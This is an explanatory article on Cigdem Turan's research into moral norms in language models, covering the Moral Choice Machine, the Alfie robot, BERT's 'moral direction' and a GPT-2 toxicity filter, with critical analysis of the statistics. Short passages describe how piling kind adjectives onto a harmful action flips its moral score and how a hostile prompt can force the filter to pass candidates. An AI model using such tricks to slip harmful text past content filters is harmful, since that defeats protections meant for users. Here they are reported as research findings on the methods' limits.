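# Cigdem Turan's work on moral directions and the Moral Choice Machine in language models

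## Who Cigdem Turan is and what her research asked

Cigdem Turan is a machine-learning researcher who has worked at the Technical University of Darmstadt (TU Darmstadt) in Germany on whether language models absorb human judgements of right and wrong from text. With Patrick Schramowski, Kristian Kersting and others, she helped build the Moral Choice Machine (2020), which scores an action by comparing a question about it with a "yes" answer and a "no" answer. She also helped build Alfie (2020), a robot that answers moral questions. In 2022 the group described a "moral direction" in BERT, a language model from Google. BERT represents phrases as points in a numerical space, and the moral direction is a line through that space along which phrases run from "don't" to "do". The group also used this direction to filter toxic text. The main papers list what each researcher contributed.

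### Career

Turan studied faces before she worked on language models. On her page at the Darmstadt lab, she lists a bachelor's course in electrical and electronics engineering at Bahcesehir University in Istanbul (2009 to 2013), a minor in social psychology during its last two years, and a doctorate at Hong Kong Polytechnic University (2013 to 2018).

Turan's doctoral thesis, *Facial image analysis and its applications to facial expression recognition* (2018), was about getting computers to recognise facial expressions. It used four standard databases to compare 27 ways of turning a face image into numbers, and proposed new recognition methods. By then, programs could identify posed expressions in one widely used database with over 98% accuracy, but spontaneous expressions in real-life conditions were still hard to recognise. The thesis also includes a behavioural experiment on how faces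 show comprehension, and Turan released its videos as a database for other researchers.

In 2018 she joined Kersting's machine-learning lab at TU Darmstadt as a postdoctoral researcher. The lab's undated page still lists facial behaviour as her main interest and gives the dates of her post as "2018 - now". *Gender Bias in BERT* (Jentzsch and Turan, 2023) gives her address as the Darmstadt computer science department. Her position since then is unconfirmed.

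### Her part in the papers

Sophie Jentzsch, Schramowski, Constantin Rothkopf and Kersting wrote the project's first study, which TU Darmstadt announced in February 2019 in a news item, *Developing a moral compass from human texts* (2019). Turan joined for the extended version, *The Moral Choice Machine* (Schramowski, Turan and colleagues, 2020), which credits the original four with the conception and design. She and Schramowski organised the text collections and retrained the models on them, and they shared the experiments, statistics and first draft with Jentzsch. The paper's comparisons between historical periods and kinds of text depend on this retraining.

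Later that year, Turan, Schramowski and colleagues (2020) presented the robot in *Alfie*, with Turan as first author. When a museum in Worms exhibited it, the robot's manufacturer, Furhat Robotics, credited the character to "the research group around Dr. Cigdem Turan" in *Providing moral guidance with a robot*. This description is generous, since she was a postdoc in someone else's lab, but it suggests that she was the public face of Alfie.

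Her share was largest in the BERT paper, published as a preprint in 2021 and in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022. Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) state in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases* that she and Schramowski contributed equally. Turan and Nico Andersen, an education researcher, designed the user study, which collected human moral judgements to compare with the model's scores. Turan then ran and analysed it. Her psychology minor and the behavioural experiment in her thesis made her a natural choice for this work. Schramowski did the study on text generation, and Kersting and Rothkopf directed the research.

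### The argument from "positive biases"

Turan explained the motive for the Moral Choice Machine in *The moral machine*, a May 2020 news article by Fitzgeorge-Balfour that the journal's publisher ran. Researchers already knew that AI picks up harmful associations from text, such as linking women with the arts and men with technology. If so, Turan asked, "shouldn't it be able to learn positive biases like human moral values"?

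A language model learns both prejudices and moral norms from patterns in how people combine words, and no label in its training marks which is which. If it picks up prejudices, it should pick up norms too. This is a good reason to look for norms in the model, but it doesn't show whether they are clear enough to measure or whether anyone can separate them from the prejudices. The group was aware of the second problem. According to Fitzgeorge-Balfour, they hoped to find out what happens to the "moral compass" when they remove a stereotype from the model.

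The word "positive" is also a problem, because people apply it afterwards to the norms they approve of, and a model trained on other texts would absorb other norms in the same way. Turan's own example suggests this. She said that marrying and becoming a good parent scored very positively in news from 1987 and 1996–97, and that in news from 2008–09 both scored somewhat lower while going to work and going to school scored higher. The paper's ranking of 127 actions modestly supports her on parenthood, with "become a good parent" third in the 1987 news, first in 1996–97 and ninth in 2008–09.

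Turan appears to have made no public statement on the wider risks of AI or on its regulation.

### Sentences as places on a map

Turan explained how a program can extract a norm from text by comparing the method to learning a world map. Words that people often use together lie close to each other on the map, so "kill" and "murder" are neighbouring cities, while "love" is a city far away. Whole sentences can be placed on the map too, and she expected "Should I kill?" to lie closer to "No, you shouldn't" than to "Yes, you should". The distances then indicate how right or wrong an action is.

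A place on this map is called an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents a word or sentence as a point in space. Embeddings usually have hundreds of numbers, whereas a paper map needs only two for each place. The numbers come from a neural network trained on a large body of text, and the training puts words or sentences with similar meanings near each other.

The comparison needs one correction. The Darmstadt papers measure closeness mainly by angle, using cosine similarity. Draw an arrow from the centre of the map to each of two points, *u* and *v*. Their cosine similarity is

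cos(*u*, *v*) = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

The top line multiplies the two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the products. The bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two arrows. The result is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. In an example with invented coordinates, "kill" is at (4, 1), "murder" at (3, 1) and "love" at (−1, 4). The similarity of "kill" and "murder" is 13 divided by about 13.04, or almost 1. For "kill" and "love" the top line is −4 + 4, so the similarity is 0. The lengths of the arrows don't affect the result, so a point at (8, 2) has a cosine similarity of exactly 1 to "kill" even though it is some way from "kill" on the map.

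Sentence embeddings matter for moral questions because a verb alone is often not enough to judge an action. People judge killing time and killing people very differently, and sentence embeddings can represent that difference, while an embedding of single words represents "kill" the same way in both phrases.

The group used two models to make such maps. The Moral Choice Machine runs on the Universal Sentence Encoder, which Google released in 2018 and which turns any sentence into a list of 512 numbers. The other model, BERT, also came from Google in 2018. Google trained it to fill in masked words in a collection of books (800 million words) and the English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words). In the BERT paper, the group used a version that combines the word embeddings into one embedding per sentence. Schramowski and colleagues warn that, because of this training text, BERT may mainly reflect English-speaking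 cultures of the 21st century.

### The finding behind the question

Turan's argument about harmful biases drew on *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases*, which Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan published in *Science* in 2017. They showed that word embeddings reproduce human stereotypes.

They adapted a test from psychology. The Implicit Association Test, which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998, measures how quickly people sort items into categories. Someone who associates flowers with pleasant things will sort faster when "flower" and "pleasant" share a response than when "insect" and "pleasant" do. The test reveals attitudes that people cannot or will not report. Psychologists used it to find a harmless preference for flowers, but also preferences for one ethnic group over another and a tendency to associate men with science and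 careers and women with the liberal arts and family.

An embedding has no reaction time, so Caliskan and colleagues put cosine similarity in its place. Take a word *w* and two sets of words, *A* and *B*. The association score is

*s*(*w*, *A*, *B*) = average of cos(*w*, *a*) over all *a* in *A* − average of cos(*w*, *b*) over all *b* in *B*

Suppose *A* contains male words and *B* contains female words. If "engineer" had an average similarity of 0.30 to the male words and 0.22 to the female words (again invented figures), its score would be 0.08. A positive score means a stronger association with men. The full test computes this score for every word in two target groups, such as technical and caring occupations, and estimates how likely the difference between the groups would be if their associations did not really differ.

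The embeddings came from ordinary web text, and the results matched a range of the human ones. For example, *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2022) notes that words such as "brother", "father" and "grandfather" lay closer to science words than their female counterparts did. Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues had found much the same thing in 2016 with a different method. *Understanding the Origins of Bias in Word Embeddings* (2018) recounts that they showed embeddings preserve the analogy "man is to computer programmer as woman is to homemaker".

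Arvind Narayanan, one of the paper's three authors, wrote in a blog post on the draft, Princeton CITP's *Language necessarily contains human biases*, that AI trained on language will "inevitably" take up these biases. The draft's title also included the word "necessarily", but the published title does not. The experiments support only the weaker claim, without "necessarily", because they show the biases in particular embeddings from particular texts.

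The Darmstadt group built on this result, and its 2019 study reused the earlier paper's title with "moral choices" in place of "biases". With generally positive words in *A* and generally negative words in *B*, the same association score can be applied to verbs to sort actions into candidates for "do" and "don't". Such a list may not deserve the name "moral", because a verb can have pleasant associations without anyone considering the action a duty.

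### Back to harmful biases

Turan later returned to bias, the other half of her argument. By then BERT and similar models had replaced the older word embeddings. The word-association test was hard to apply to them because BERT gives a word a different embedding in each context. Jentzsch and Turan therefore measured gender bias in the output of programs built on these models to judge whether a film review is positive or negative.

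They started with seven public models from the BERT family and trained each further on reviews from the film site IMDB. They used three lists of gendered words (from 5 pairs of pronouns up to 341 pairs of terms) and three treatments of the training reviews, which gave 63 trained models. For the test, they made two versions of every review, one with all gendered words male and one with all female. Each model rated both versions from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive), and its bias was the male rating minus the female rating, averaged over the reviews.

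Of these, 57 showed a highly significant bias; 41 favoured the male versions and 16 the female ones. Deleting or balancing the gendered words in the training reviews made little consistent difference. The choice of starting model had a large effect, and within each family the larger models had larger biases. Jentzsch and Turan conclude that the bias most likely came from the public models rather than the film reviews.

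The effects were small, with average absolute shifts in rating from about 0.002 to 0.017 on a scale from 0 to 1. According to the paper, the large number of reviews probably helped the results reach significance. Still, the results are decent evidence that BERT-type models carry human prejudices into tasks unrelated to gender, which is the premise Turan's argument starts from.

### What "deontological" means in this work

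The Darmstadt researchers describe the norms they look for as "deontological". Deontological theories base the rightness of an action on rules and duties, consequentialist theories base it on results, and virtue ethics focuses on what kind of person one should be. Schramowski and colleagues take from deontology the idea that some actions are required, permitted or forbidden in themselves, and they treat norms as universal rules about what to do and not do. Their approach scores "Should I lie?" without information about who is lying, to whom, or with what result.

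They also distinguish morality, the individual's sense of right and wrong, from ethics, the arrangements of a community, so they phrase their questions with "Should I" rather than "Should one". The distinction is hard to maintain in practice. In the same paper, they say they measure the social acceptance of verbs, and their question forms include "Is it polite to…?" and "Is it recommended to…?", which bring in manners and prudence as well as duty.

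So "deontological" is a loose label, which describes the form of the question better than the source of the judgement. A deontological theory normally explains why an act is wrong and how to handle conflicts between duties, and a verb's score does neither. Consequences can also affect the answer even when the question leaves them out. People presumably write about poisoning with disapproval partly because of what poison does, and an embedding trained on their sentences will reflect that.

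The BERT paper is more careful here. Schramowski and colleagues say that they use "morality" in a descriptive sense, for the norms people hold, and that they do not aim to show that a model understands morality. They write that language models "do not offer a view on what is actually right or wrong" and that nobody should use them for actual advice.

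## The Moral Choice Machine and the robot Alfie

Jentzsch, Schramowski, Rothkopf and Kersting presented the first Moral Choice Machine at a conference on AI and ethics in early 2019. They scored 100 single verbs, such as "smile" and "murder". They also wrote that it is fine to kill time but not living beings, but reported no scores for those phrases. In the 2020 version, which Turan joined, Schramowski and colleagues scored actions in context, such as "kill time" and "have a gun to hunt animals". They also retrained the sentence model on texts from different centuries to see whether the scores would change.

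### How the machine scores an action

To score "kill people", the program first puts the phrase into ten questions. Three of them begin "Should I", "Shall I" and "May I". The other seven ask whether it is okay, allowed, recommended, desired, polite, good behaviour or exemplary to kill people. Each question comes with two opposite answers, such as "Yes, you should" and "No, you should not". The Universal Sentence Encoder turns the question and both answers into embeddings, and the program computes

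bias = cos(yes, question) − cos(no, question)

If "Should I kill people?" had a similarity of 0.50 to the "yes" answer and 0.56 to the "no" answer (invented figures), its bias would be −0.06. An action's moral bias is its average bias over the ten questions. For "kill people" the real average is −0.047, so the "no" answers were slightly closer. For "kill time" it is 0.009, so the "yes" answers were barely closer.

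The answers never mention the action. "Yes, you should" has the same embedding whether the question is about killing or greeting, so only the question moves. If every embedding is scaled to length 1, the formula becomes

bias = question · (yes − no)

The score depends only on the question's position along a fixed line from "no" to "yes". Seven of the ten questions use the same line because they have the same answers, "Yes, it is" and "No, it is not".

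Schramowski and colleagues used ten questions because the wording can change the answer. For example, an action may be okay without being recommended. The average gives permission, advice and good manners equal weight.

The scores cover a narrow range, from −0.061 ("eat animal products") to 0.036 ("greet my friend") among the actions in context. Zero is a poor dividing line between good and bad. Schramowski and colleagues found that the boundary for single verbs was about −0.02, and harmless phrases such as "eat bread" (−0.041) and "go to church" (−0.040) score well below zero. "Kill time" has a small score but ranks 15th from the top, just behind "cuddle a prisoner".

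Scores from the two papers can't be compared directly, because the 2019 scores are ten times larger. "Smile", for example, scores 0.348 in the 2019 paper and 0.034 in the 2020 paper, probably because the first added up the ten biases and the second averaged them. Some group averages in the 2020 paper are still on the old scale and don't match its own table.

### Choosing the verbs and checking the scores

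Jentzsch and colleagues identified good and bad verbs without asking people to rate them. They started with lists of pleasant words, such as "vacation", "diamond" and "honest", and unpleasant words, such as "cancer", "poverty" and "murder", that psychologists had used in Implicit Association Tests. They then took about 20,000 verbs from word embeddings that Google had made from news text and scored each verb by how much closer it lay to the pleasant words than to the unpleasant ones. The 50 highest-scoring verbs became the "Do's" and the 50 lowest the "Don'ts".

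The lists are odd guides to conduct. The Do's include "brunch", "sightsee" and "purl". The Don'ts include "torture" and "slander", but also "miscount", "rot" and "exculpate", which means to clear someone of blame. Jentzsch and colleagues attribute the inclusion of "exculpate" to its close connection with wrongdoing. Seventeen of the 100 verbs, among them "love", "hug", "poison" and "murder", were already on the starting lists, which made them more likely to be selected.

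As a check, Jentzsch and colleagues looked up the verbs in AFINN, a dictionary that rates the emotional tone of words from −5 to 5. It covered only 43 of them, but those ratings clearly agreed with the division into Do's and Don'ts, averaging 2.34 for the Do's and −2.37 for the Don'ts.

They then scored all 100 verbs with the Moral Choice Machine. The Do's scored significantly higher than the Don'ts, and the correlation between the association scores and the moral biases was 0.73, where 1 would be a perfect match. The association scores use word embeddings trained on news, while the moral biases use sentence embeddings trained on forums, question-and-answer sites, news and Wikipedia. The correlation is therefore decent evidence that two models trained on different texts order these verbs similarly. It does not measure agreement with people, which the group tested only in its later work on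 BERT.

The choice of verbs probably also raised the figure. Jentzsch and colleagues kept the verbs at the two extremes and left out the thousands in between, where the two measures would have been less likely to agree. The order within the Don'ts is less convincing, because "rot", "slur" and "damage" all score below "murder".

Jentzsch and colleagues separately checked the method on gender associations, where earlier research had established what to expect. They asked questions such as "Was the plumber here today?" and compared the answers "Yes, he was" and "Yes, she was". The comparison linked plumbers, presidents and undertakers with men, and nurses, receptionists and maids with women. This supports the basic technique, since comparing a question with two answers recovered associations that other methods had found in text.

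### Actions in context

Adding context helps most when the verb stays the same, and the resulting orderings are sensible. From most to least acceptable, the order for "kill" is "kill time", "kill a killer", "kill mosquitos", "kill" on its own and "kill people". Having a gun to hunt animals scores above having a gun to kill people.

Comparisons between different verbs are much worse. "Eat animal products" and "pursue the truth" (−0.049) both score below "kill people", and "marry a man" has the same score as "kill people". "Eat meat" and "be vegetarian" are both among the 25 most negative phrases, while "torture prisoners" is about neutral at 0.003 and is among the 25 most positive. Schramowski and colleagues reported several of these results and called the ranking of totally different actions "questionable".

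They also found an easy way to fool the machine, which is to add kind adjectives to a harmful action:

| Action | Moral bias |
|---|---|
| Harm people | −0.058 |
| Harm good people | −0.035 |
| Harm good and nice people | −0.026 |
| Harm good, nice and friendly people | −0.021 |
| Harm good, nice, friendly, positive, lovely, sweet and funny people | 0.019 |

The last phrase scores higher than "kill time", although the victims' good qualities don't excuse the harm. The encoder's design probably explains this. The version the group used for these experiments averages the embeddings of the words in a sentence before processing them further, so seven kind words can outweigh one "harm".

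The Moral Choice Machine also handles negation poorly. Other researchers had found in 2019 that language models are about as likely to produce a false negated statement as the true one, and Schramowski and colleagues confirmed the problem for their own system. This matters because the method's two answers differ only in "yes", "no" and "not".

The researchers proposed to improve the poor rankings by training the model further on actions that people had already given moral scores. That might well work, but a model trained on labelled examples could not support the original claim that ordinary text contains moral norms without anyone labelling them.

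### Retraining on old and new texts

In its 2019 announcement, TU Darmstadt compared embeddings to a microscope for studying the moral values of text collections and how those values develop. Turan and Schramowski applied this idea in the 2020 paper by further training Google's encoder on one collection at a time. The main task was to predict the sentences before and after a given sentence. They reasoned that the model would have to learn how words are used in the collection, which would shift its moral associations.

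The collections were very different in size:

- Reuters news from 1987 (about 107,000 sentences), 1996–97 (11.7 million) and 2008–09 (12.1 million)
- digitised books from 1510–1699 (1.4 million), 1700–1799 (3.4 million) and 1800–1899 (231 million)
- religious texts, including the Bible and the Quran, together with the constitutions of 193 countries (about 168,000 in all)

After each retraining, the group scored 127 actions and ranked them. Ranks are safer to compare than raw scores because the whole scale shifts from one collection to the next. In the religious and constitutional set, for example, every action scores above zero, even "be an evil person" (0.029).

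The table gives some of the ranks, where 1 is the most positive. "Absent" means that the action and its context never occur together within two consecutive sentences of that collection.

| Action | News 1987 | News 1996–97 | News 2008–09 | Religious and constitutional | Books 1510–1699 | Books 1700–1799 | Books 1800–1899 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kill time | 51 | 76 | 1 | 16 | 63 | 79 | 24 |
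| Be moral | 27 | 68 | 53 | 121 | 19 | 32 | 113 |
| Kill people | 107 | 123 | 84 | 67 | 75 | 98 | 122 |
| Travel to Germany | 66 | 48 | 45 | 2 (absent) | 21 | 18 | 32 |
| Divorce my wife | 123 (absent) | 115 | 125 | 96 | 47 | 28 | 123 |
| Trust a machine | 73 (absent) | 86 | 56 | 118 (absent) | 97 (absent) | 121 | 13 |

Some of the results are plausible, such as "go to church" ranking 11th in the religious and constitutional texts and 94th in the 1987 news. But "kill time" jumps from 76th to first in about twelve years of news, and it is hard to believe that attitudes to idleness changed that much. A change in how reporters used the words, or chance in the training, seems more likely.

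"Kill people" ranks 67th, 75th and 84th out of 127, which doesn't support Schramowski and colleagues' claim that all the sources show killing people to be extremely negative. In the religious and constitutional texts, it ranks well above "be moral". In the oldest books, "torture my friend" ranks third from the top and "eat vegetables" is in the bottom five.

The absent phrases, which Schramowski and colleagues marked with asterisks, are a bigger problem for the claim that the method tracks moral change. In the 1987 news, nine of the 20 ranks in their summary table and four of the five most positive actions have an asterisk. The word "divorce" doesn't occur in that collection, yet "divorce my wife" ranks 123rd. In the religious and constitutional set, the second most positive of all 127 actions is "travel to Germany", which is also absent.

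If a phrase doesn't appear in the retraining text, its score must come from somewhere else. It may be left over from Google's original training on modern text, or retraining may have changed the embeddings of other words and moved the phrase along with them. Either way, the score doesn't measure what Reuters journalists in 1987 thought about divorce. Schramowski and colleagues observe that scores change whether or not a phrase occurs, and leave the reasons to future work. This weakens their case, because if a score can change without any mention of the action, the change alone is poor evidence that attitudes to the action have changed.

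The parenthood example Turan gave Fitzgeorge-Balfour has better support, because "become a good parent" occurs in all three news collections. Its fall from first to ninth place could still be noise. The main paper gives no results from retraining twice on the same text, which would show how far ranks move by chance. Retraining clearly changes the scores, but the experiment can't separate a change in values from changes in subject matter, vocabulary or collection size.

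### Alfie

Schramowski and colleagues ended the 2020 paper by suggesting future work, including a robot with a moral bias that users could teach and revise. Turan and colleagues demonstrated such a robot, Alfie, later that year. It runs on a Furhat, a commercial social robot with a customisable face and voice.

A user asks Alfie a moral question aloud, and the software turns the question into a score. The answer is positive if the score is above 0.1, negative if it is below −0.1, and neutral if it is in between. Alfie also responds with a facial expression showing one of eight emotions. The scores come from a version of the Moral Choice Machine that the group had adapted to BERT. The same cut-offs would not work with the original version, because its scores for "kill time" and "kill people" would both count as neutral.

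A user who disagrees with Alfie can offer a different answer, which the software saves, but the correction has no effect until someone retrains the model. Turan and colleagues' two-page paper on this design reports no user results, so it is unknown how often people disagreed with Alfie or whether their corrections improved its answers.

Alfie met the public in Worms, in a city museum exhibition marking 500 years since Martin Luther refused to recant his writings in the city in 1521. According to Furhat Robotics, the exhibition traced the idea of freedom of conscience through history, and Alfie stood at the end of the timeline to represent the present and possible future of moral decision-making. The company does not report any results from visitors.

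When Alfie answers yes or no with a matching expression, the user has little to argue with. On the university's project page, Schramowski and colleagues acknowledge that users cannot yet debate a moral dilemma with the Moral Choice Machine, and they hope it will one day explain its decisions. Letting users correct its answers also raises the question of whose view should prevail when two users disagree. If the group retrained one shared model on everyone's answers, the model could average out minority views.

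Later work from the same lab, without Turan, avoided both the retraining and the shared model. In *Revision Transformers*, Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022) proposed keeping a user's corrections in a separate store. When the user asks a question, the program searches the store for a similar entry and places it in front of the question, so that the unchanged language model can use the correction when it answers.

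They tested this on a large collection of moral judgements. Without corrections, the model's answers matched the collection's verdicts 63% of the time. A store of about 30,000 corrections raised this to 86%, as high as a store of nearly 400,000, and about 3,000 further corrections raised it to 91%. Friedrich and colleagues simulated the users by taking the corrections from the same collection, so the test doesn't show how well the method would work with real people, whose corrections may be inconsistent or change from day to day.

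## The moral direction in BERT and its use as a text filter

The Moral Choice Machine needs a question and two answers for every judgement, but the group then developed a score for any phrase, including a sentence that a computer is still writing. In the 2019 preprint *BERT has a Moral Compass*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues moved from Google's sentence encoder to BERT and described a line through BERT's embeddings that separates good actions from bad ones. *Language Models have a Moral Dimension* (2021) added tests on people and a text filter. Schramowski and colleagues published the revised paper under a new title in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2022.

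### From two answers to one line

The 2019 preprint first applied the earlier question-and-answer method to BERT. Over the 100 Do's and Don'ts, the correlation between moral bias and the verbs' association scores rose from 0.73 to 0.88, though both were still computer-generated measures.

To find the moral direction, Schramowski and colleagues adapted a method from Bolukbasi and colleagues, who had found a "gender direction" in word embeddings by studying the differences between paired male and female words. Actions don't come in such pairs, since "poison", for example, has no obvious opposite. The group therefore applied principal component analysis to the embeddings of a mixed set of good, bad and neutral verbs.

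Principal component analysis finds the line along which a cloud of points is most spread out. If the cloud is shaped like a cigar, the line runs along its length. This line is the first principal component. The second runs at right angles to it, in the direction of the greatest remaining spread, and so on. Measure each point *x* from the centre of the cloud, and the first component is the arrow *m* of length 1 that makes

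sum of (*x* · *m*)² over all points

as large as possible. The product *x* · *m* is the point's position along the line.

In an example with invented coordinates, "thank" is at (4, 3), "hug" at (3, 4), "harm" at (−3, −4) and "kill" at (−4, −3). The first component points in the direction of about (0.71, 0.71). "Thank" and "hug" are both at 4.95 on this line, and "harm" and "kill" are both at −4.95. The line accounts for 98% of the variance, which is the total squared distance of the points from the centre. A new phrase at (2, 0) would score 1.41, even though it wasn't used to find the line.

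The calculation uses no moral labels, and the choice of which end of the line is positive is arbitrary. In the 2019 preprint, good actions had negative scores, with "welcome" at −7.9 and "slaughter" at 7.9, but the later paper reversed the scale.

### How BERT scores a phrase

For the published method, Schramowski and colleagues used 64 verbs. (Their methods text gives the number as 54, but the supplement lists 64.) Of these, 24 are clearly positive, such as "hug" and "thank", and 24 clearly negative, such as "torture" and "bully". The other 16 include "eat", "travel", "lie" and "divorce". The program puts each verb into the ten question templates of the Moral Choice Machine and averages the ten embeddings. The first principal component of the 64 averages is the moral direction *m*. Any phrase with embedding *u* then has the score

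moral score = *u* · *m*

rescaled so that "killing people" is at −1.

The Moral Choice Machine also measures position along a fixed line, but it sets that line with "yes" and "no" answers, so each phrase has to be a question. The moral direction is set by verbs instead, so it can score an action without a question around it. This change slightly raised the agreement with people.

The first component accounts for 25.64% of the variance among the verbs. Schramowski and colleagues call this "the majority", although it is only the largest share. The better evidence for singling out this component is that its scores agree well with human judgements, while the second and third components have correlations of 0.03 and −0.01 with them. The Universal Sentence Encoder had no such dominant direction, as its first two components accounted for 12.11% and 7.86% of the variance.

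The group also had BERT fill in a blank. For "Killing people is a … behaviour", its top suggestions, leaving out "common", were "criminal", "dangerous" and "bad". For "Harming strangers", they were "dangerous", "normal" and "natural". The results are easy to read, but they include no number to compare with human answers.

Some of the early judgements were strange. In the 2019 preprint, "travel to Germany" scored worse than "travel to North Korea" and "lie to my boyfriend". Schramowski and colleagues suggested that historical material in Wikipedia might be the cause. "Divorce my wife" scored slightly worse than "steal other's work".

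### Two studies with people

To test whether the moral score matches human judgement, the group gave people a questionnaire of 117 yes-or-no questions, which Turan helped design. Of these, 23 were about atomic actions, such as "kill", and 82 added context, as in "kill time". The other 12 used "be", "become" and "have", which mean little without context.

In Darmstadt, 29 people aged 18 to 35 took part. For a broader sample, the group recruited 282 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. It dropped those who failed control questions or gave mostly the same answer, which left 234 people in ten countries. The group had aimed for about 60 people from each continent, but got only five from Africa and four from Australia. About three quarters of the sample came from Brazil, India, the United Kingdom and the United States.

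An action's human score is 1 if everyone answered "yes", −1 if everyone answered "no" and 0 if answers were evenly split. The correlation between the moral score and the human score was 0.78 for the Darmstadt group and 0.79 for the online group. This is strong agreement for a method that used no human ratings, but it leaves about 40% of the variation in human scores unexplained. The questionnaire also deliberately included very good and very bad verbs, which are the easiest to tell apart.

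The table compares some of the moral scores in the 2021 version of the paper with the Darmstadt answers.

| Action | Moral score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting my friend | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Stealing money | −0.6 | −1.0 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 |
| Helping old people | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Having savings | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Eating meat | −0.5 | 0.0 |
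| Having a gun to hunt animals | −0.6 | −0.1 |

The direction handles the group's favourite example well. It rates "killing time" as clearly acceptable and puts "killing people" at the bottom, whereas the question-and-answer score for "killing time" was slightly negative. But the direction also rates "helping old people" as neutral and places "eating meat" closer to "eating humans" (−0.7) than to "eating" (0.0).

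The 2022 version moves "killing time" to 0.4 and "eating meat" to −0.6. On meat, the Darmstadt participants were evenly split (0.0), but the online participants mostly approved (0.8). BERT's score is well below both groups' scores, and because the groups disagree, a single moral direction can't match both.

Schramowski and colleagues also tested GPT-3, a much larger model from OpenAI, on the questionnaire after giving it the answers to "Should I kill?" and "Should I love?". Its answers matched the human verdicts, reduced to yes or no, 86.48% of the time, compared with 53.98% for random answers. They had no access to GPT-3's embeddings, so they couldn't test whether it had a moral direction like BERT's.

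A larger test used 966 pairs of sentences from a collection of moral judgements that Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published in 2021. The moral score was right on 813 pairs (84.16%), while guessing would get about half right. This is useful support because the sentences came from outside the Darmstadt project.

### How much depends on the verbs

People chose the 64 verbs, and three quarters of them come from the two moral extremes, so perhaps any method would find a moral direction in the set. To check this, Schramowski and colleagues repeated the analysis on three random sets of 64 verbs drawn from the 1,000 most common English verbs. The correlations with the human scores were 0.64, 0.60 and −0.01, compared with 0.78 for the chosen verbs.

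The first two results are impressive because those sets are full of verbs with little moral content, such as "fry" and "import". The third is a complete failure. The first component explained only 14% to 15% of the variance in all three sets. So the moral direction is not simply the main direction of variation in BERT's embeddings, and a researcher who started from ordinary verbs could miss it.

In another check, the group replaced its verbs with the same number of different Do's and Don'ts. The new direction was nearly the same as the old one, with a correlation of 0.92. The result therefore doesn't depend on the particular verbs chosen, as long as the set contrasts good actions with bad ones.

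The moral direction could partly be a measure of pleasantness. Jentzsch and colleagues originally picked their Do's and Don'ts by their closeness to pleasant and unpleasant words, and a replacement set from the same lists has the same slant. Verbs for pleasant but wrong actions, or for unpleasant duties, would be a better test.

### The test of whether context matters

Schramowski and colleagues also used the Darmstadt answers to test whether context changes people's judgements. For each phrase with context, they took the absolute difference between its human score and that of the bare verb. They reported that these differences were significantly above zero on Wilcoxon's signed-rank test (T = 2278, Z = −7.114, p < 0.001).

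The test could hardly have come out any other way. A difference without its sign is never negative, so even random variation in the answers produces values above zero. The reported figures fit this explanation. Wilcoxon's test ranks the differences by size and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. With 67 non-zero differences, the largest possible total is

67 × 68 / 2 = 2278

which is exactly the reported T. Every difference counted as positive because the calculation had made it positive.

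The reported effect size of 1.34 is also impossible, because this measure cannot exceed 1. Dividing 7.114 by the square root of 28 gives 1.34, so the researchers may have used roughly the number of participants when they should have used the number of differences. The T and Z values are the same in the 2021 preprint and its February 2022 revision.

The conclusion itself is almost certainly right. "Helping" has a human score of 0.7 and "helping a thief" has −0.7, so approval fell from about 85% to about 15%. "Killing" has a score of −0.9 and "killing time" has 0.3. Chance is unlikely to explain changes this large, even with 29 people. A sound test would compare each participant's answers to the bare verb and the longer phrase.

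### How the filter works

A score for any phrase can also guide a program that writes text. Schramowski and colleagues tested this on GPT-2, a model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 writes by repeatedly choosing the next word or part of a word. The filter adds a step before each choice:

1. GPT-2 calculates how likely each possible next word is.
2. The usual sampling settings discard all but the most likely candidates.
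3. The program adds each remaining candidate to the whole text so far, including the user's prompt, and BERT supplies a moral score for the result.
4. The program removes candidates whose score is below a chosen threshold, but always keeps at least five.
5. GPT-2 picks one of the remaining words, and the process starts again.

Suppose the text so far is "She saw the old man and decided to". With a threshold of 0, the filter would probably keep the candidate "help" and remove "rob". A blacklist of swear words would allow both.

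The rule about keeping five words prevents the program from getting stuck but weakens the filter. BERT scores the prompt together with the new word, so a hostile prompt can pull every candidate below the threshold, and the filter then has to let some through.

### Did it reduce toxic text?

The test came from *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), which collected 100,000 sentences from web pages linked on Reddit and cut each in half, so that a model could continue the first half. Perspective, an automated tool, rates how likely a text is to be toxic, meaning rude or disrespectful enough to make people leave a discussion. A rating of 0.5 or more counts as toxic. The main measure is the chance that a model produces at least one toxic continuation in a fixed number of tries.

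The two main alternatives to the filter were DAPT and PPLM. DAPT trains GPT-2 further on non-toxic text. PPLM leaves the model's parameters unchanged but adjusts its internal calculations as it generates text, using a classifier trained to recognise toxic text.

| Method | Tries per prompt | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, original settings | 25 | 0.87 | 0.47 |
| GPT-2, changed settings, no filter | 10 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
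| List of banned words | 25 | 0.81 | 0.42 |
| DAPT | 25 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| PPLM | 10 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Moral filter, threshold −0.5 | 10 | 0.44 | 0.13 |
| Moral filter, threshold 0 | 10 | 0.31 | 0.07 |
| Moral filter, threshold 0.5 | 10 | 0.29 | 0.06 |

On toxic prompts, the chance of toxic output fell from 0.87 to 0.31 at a threshold of 0. This drop overstates the filter's effect, because Schramowski and colleagues had also changed the sampling settings to give it more candidates, and the chance was 0.71 for GPT-2 with these settings and no filter. They also made ten tries per prompt, while Gehman and colleagues had made 25 for most methods, and fewer tries mean fewer chances to produce something toxic.

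If every toxic prompt carried the same risk on each try, a chance of 0.87 over 25 tries would become about 0.56 over ten. Real prompts vary in risk, which makes the drop smaller, so the number of tries could explain the whole fall from 0.87 to 0.71. The fairest measure of the filter is therefore the fall from 0.71 to 0.31, which is still large.

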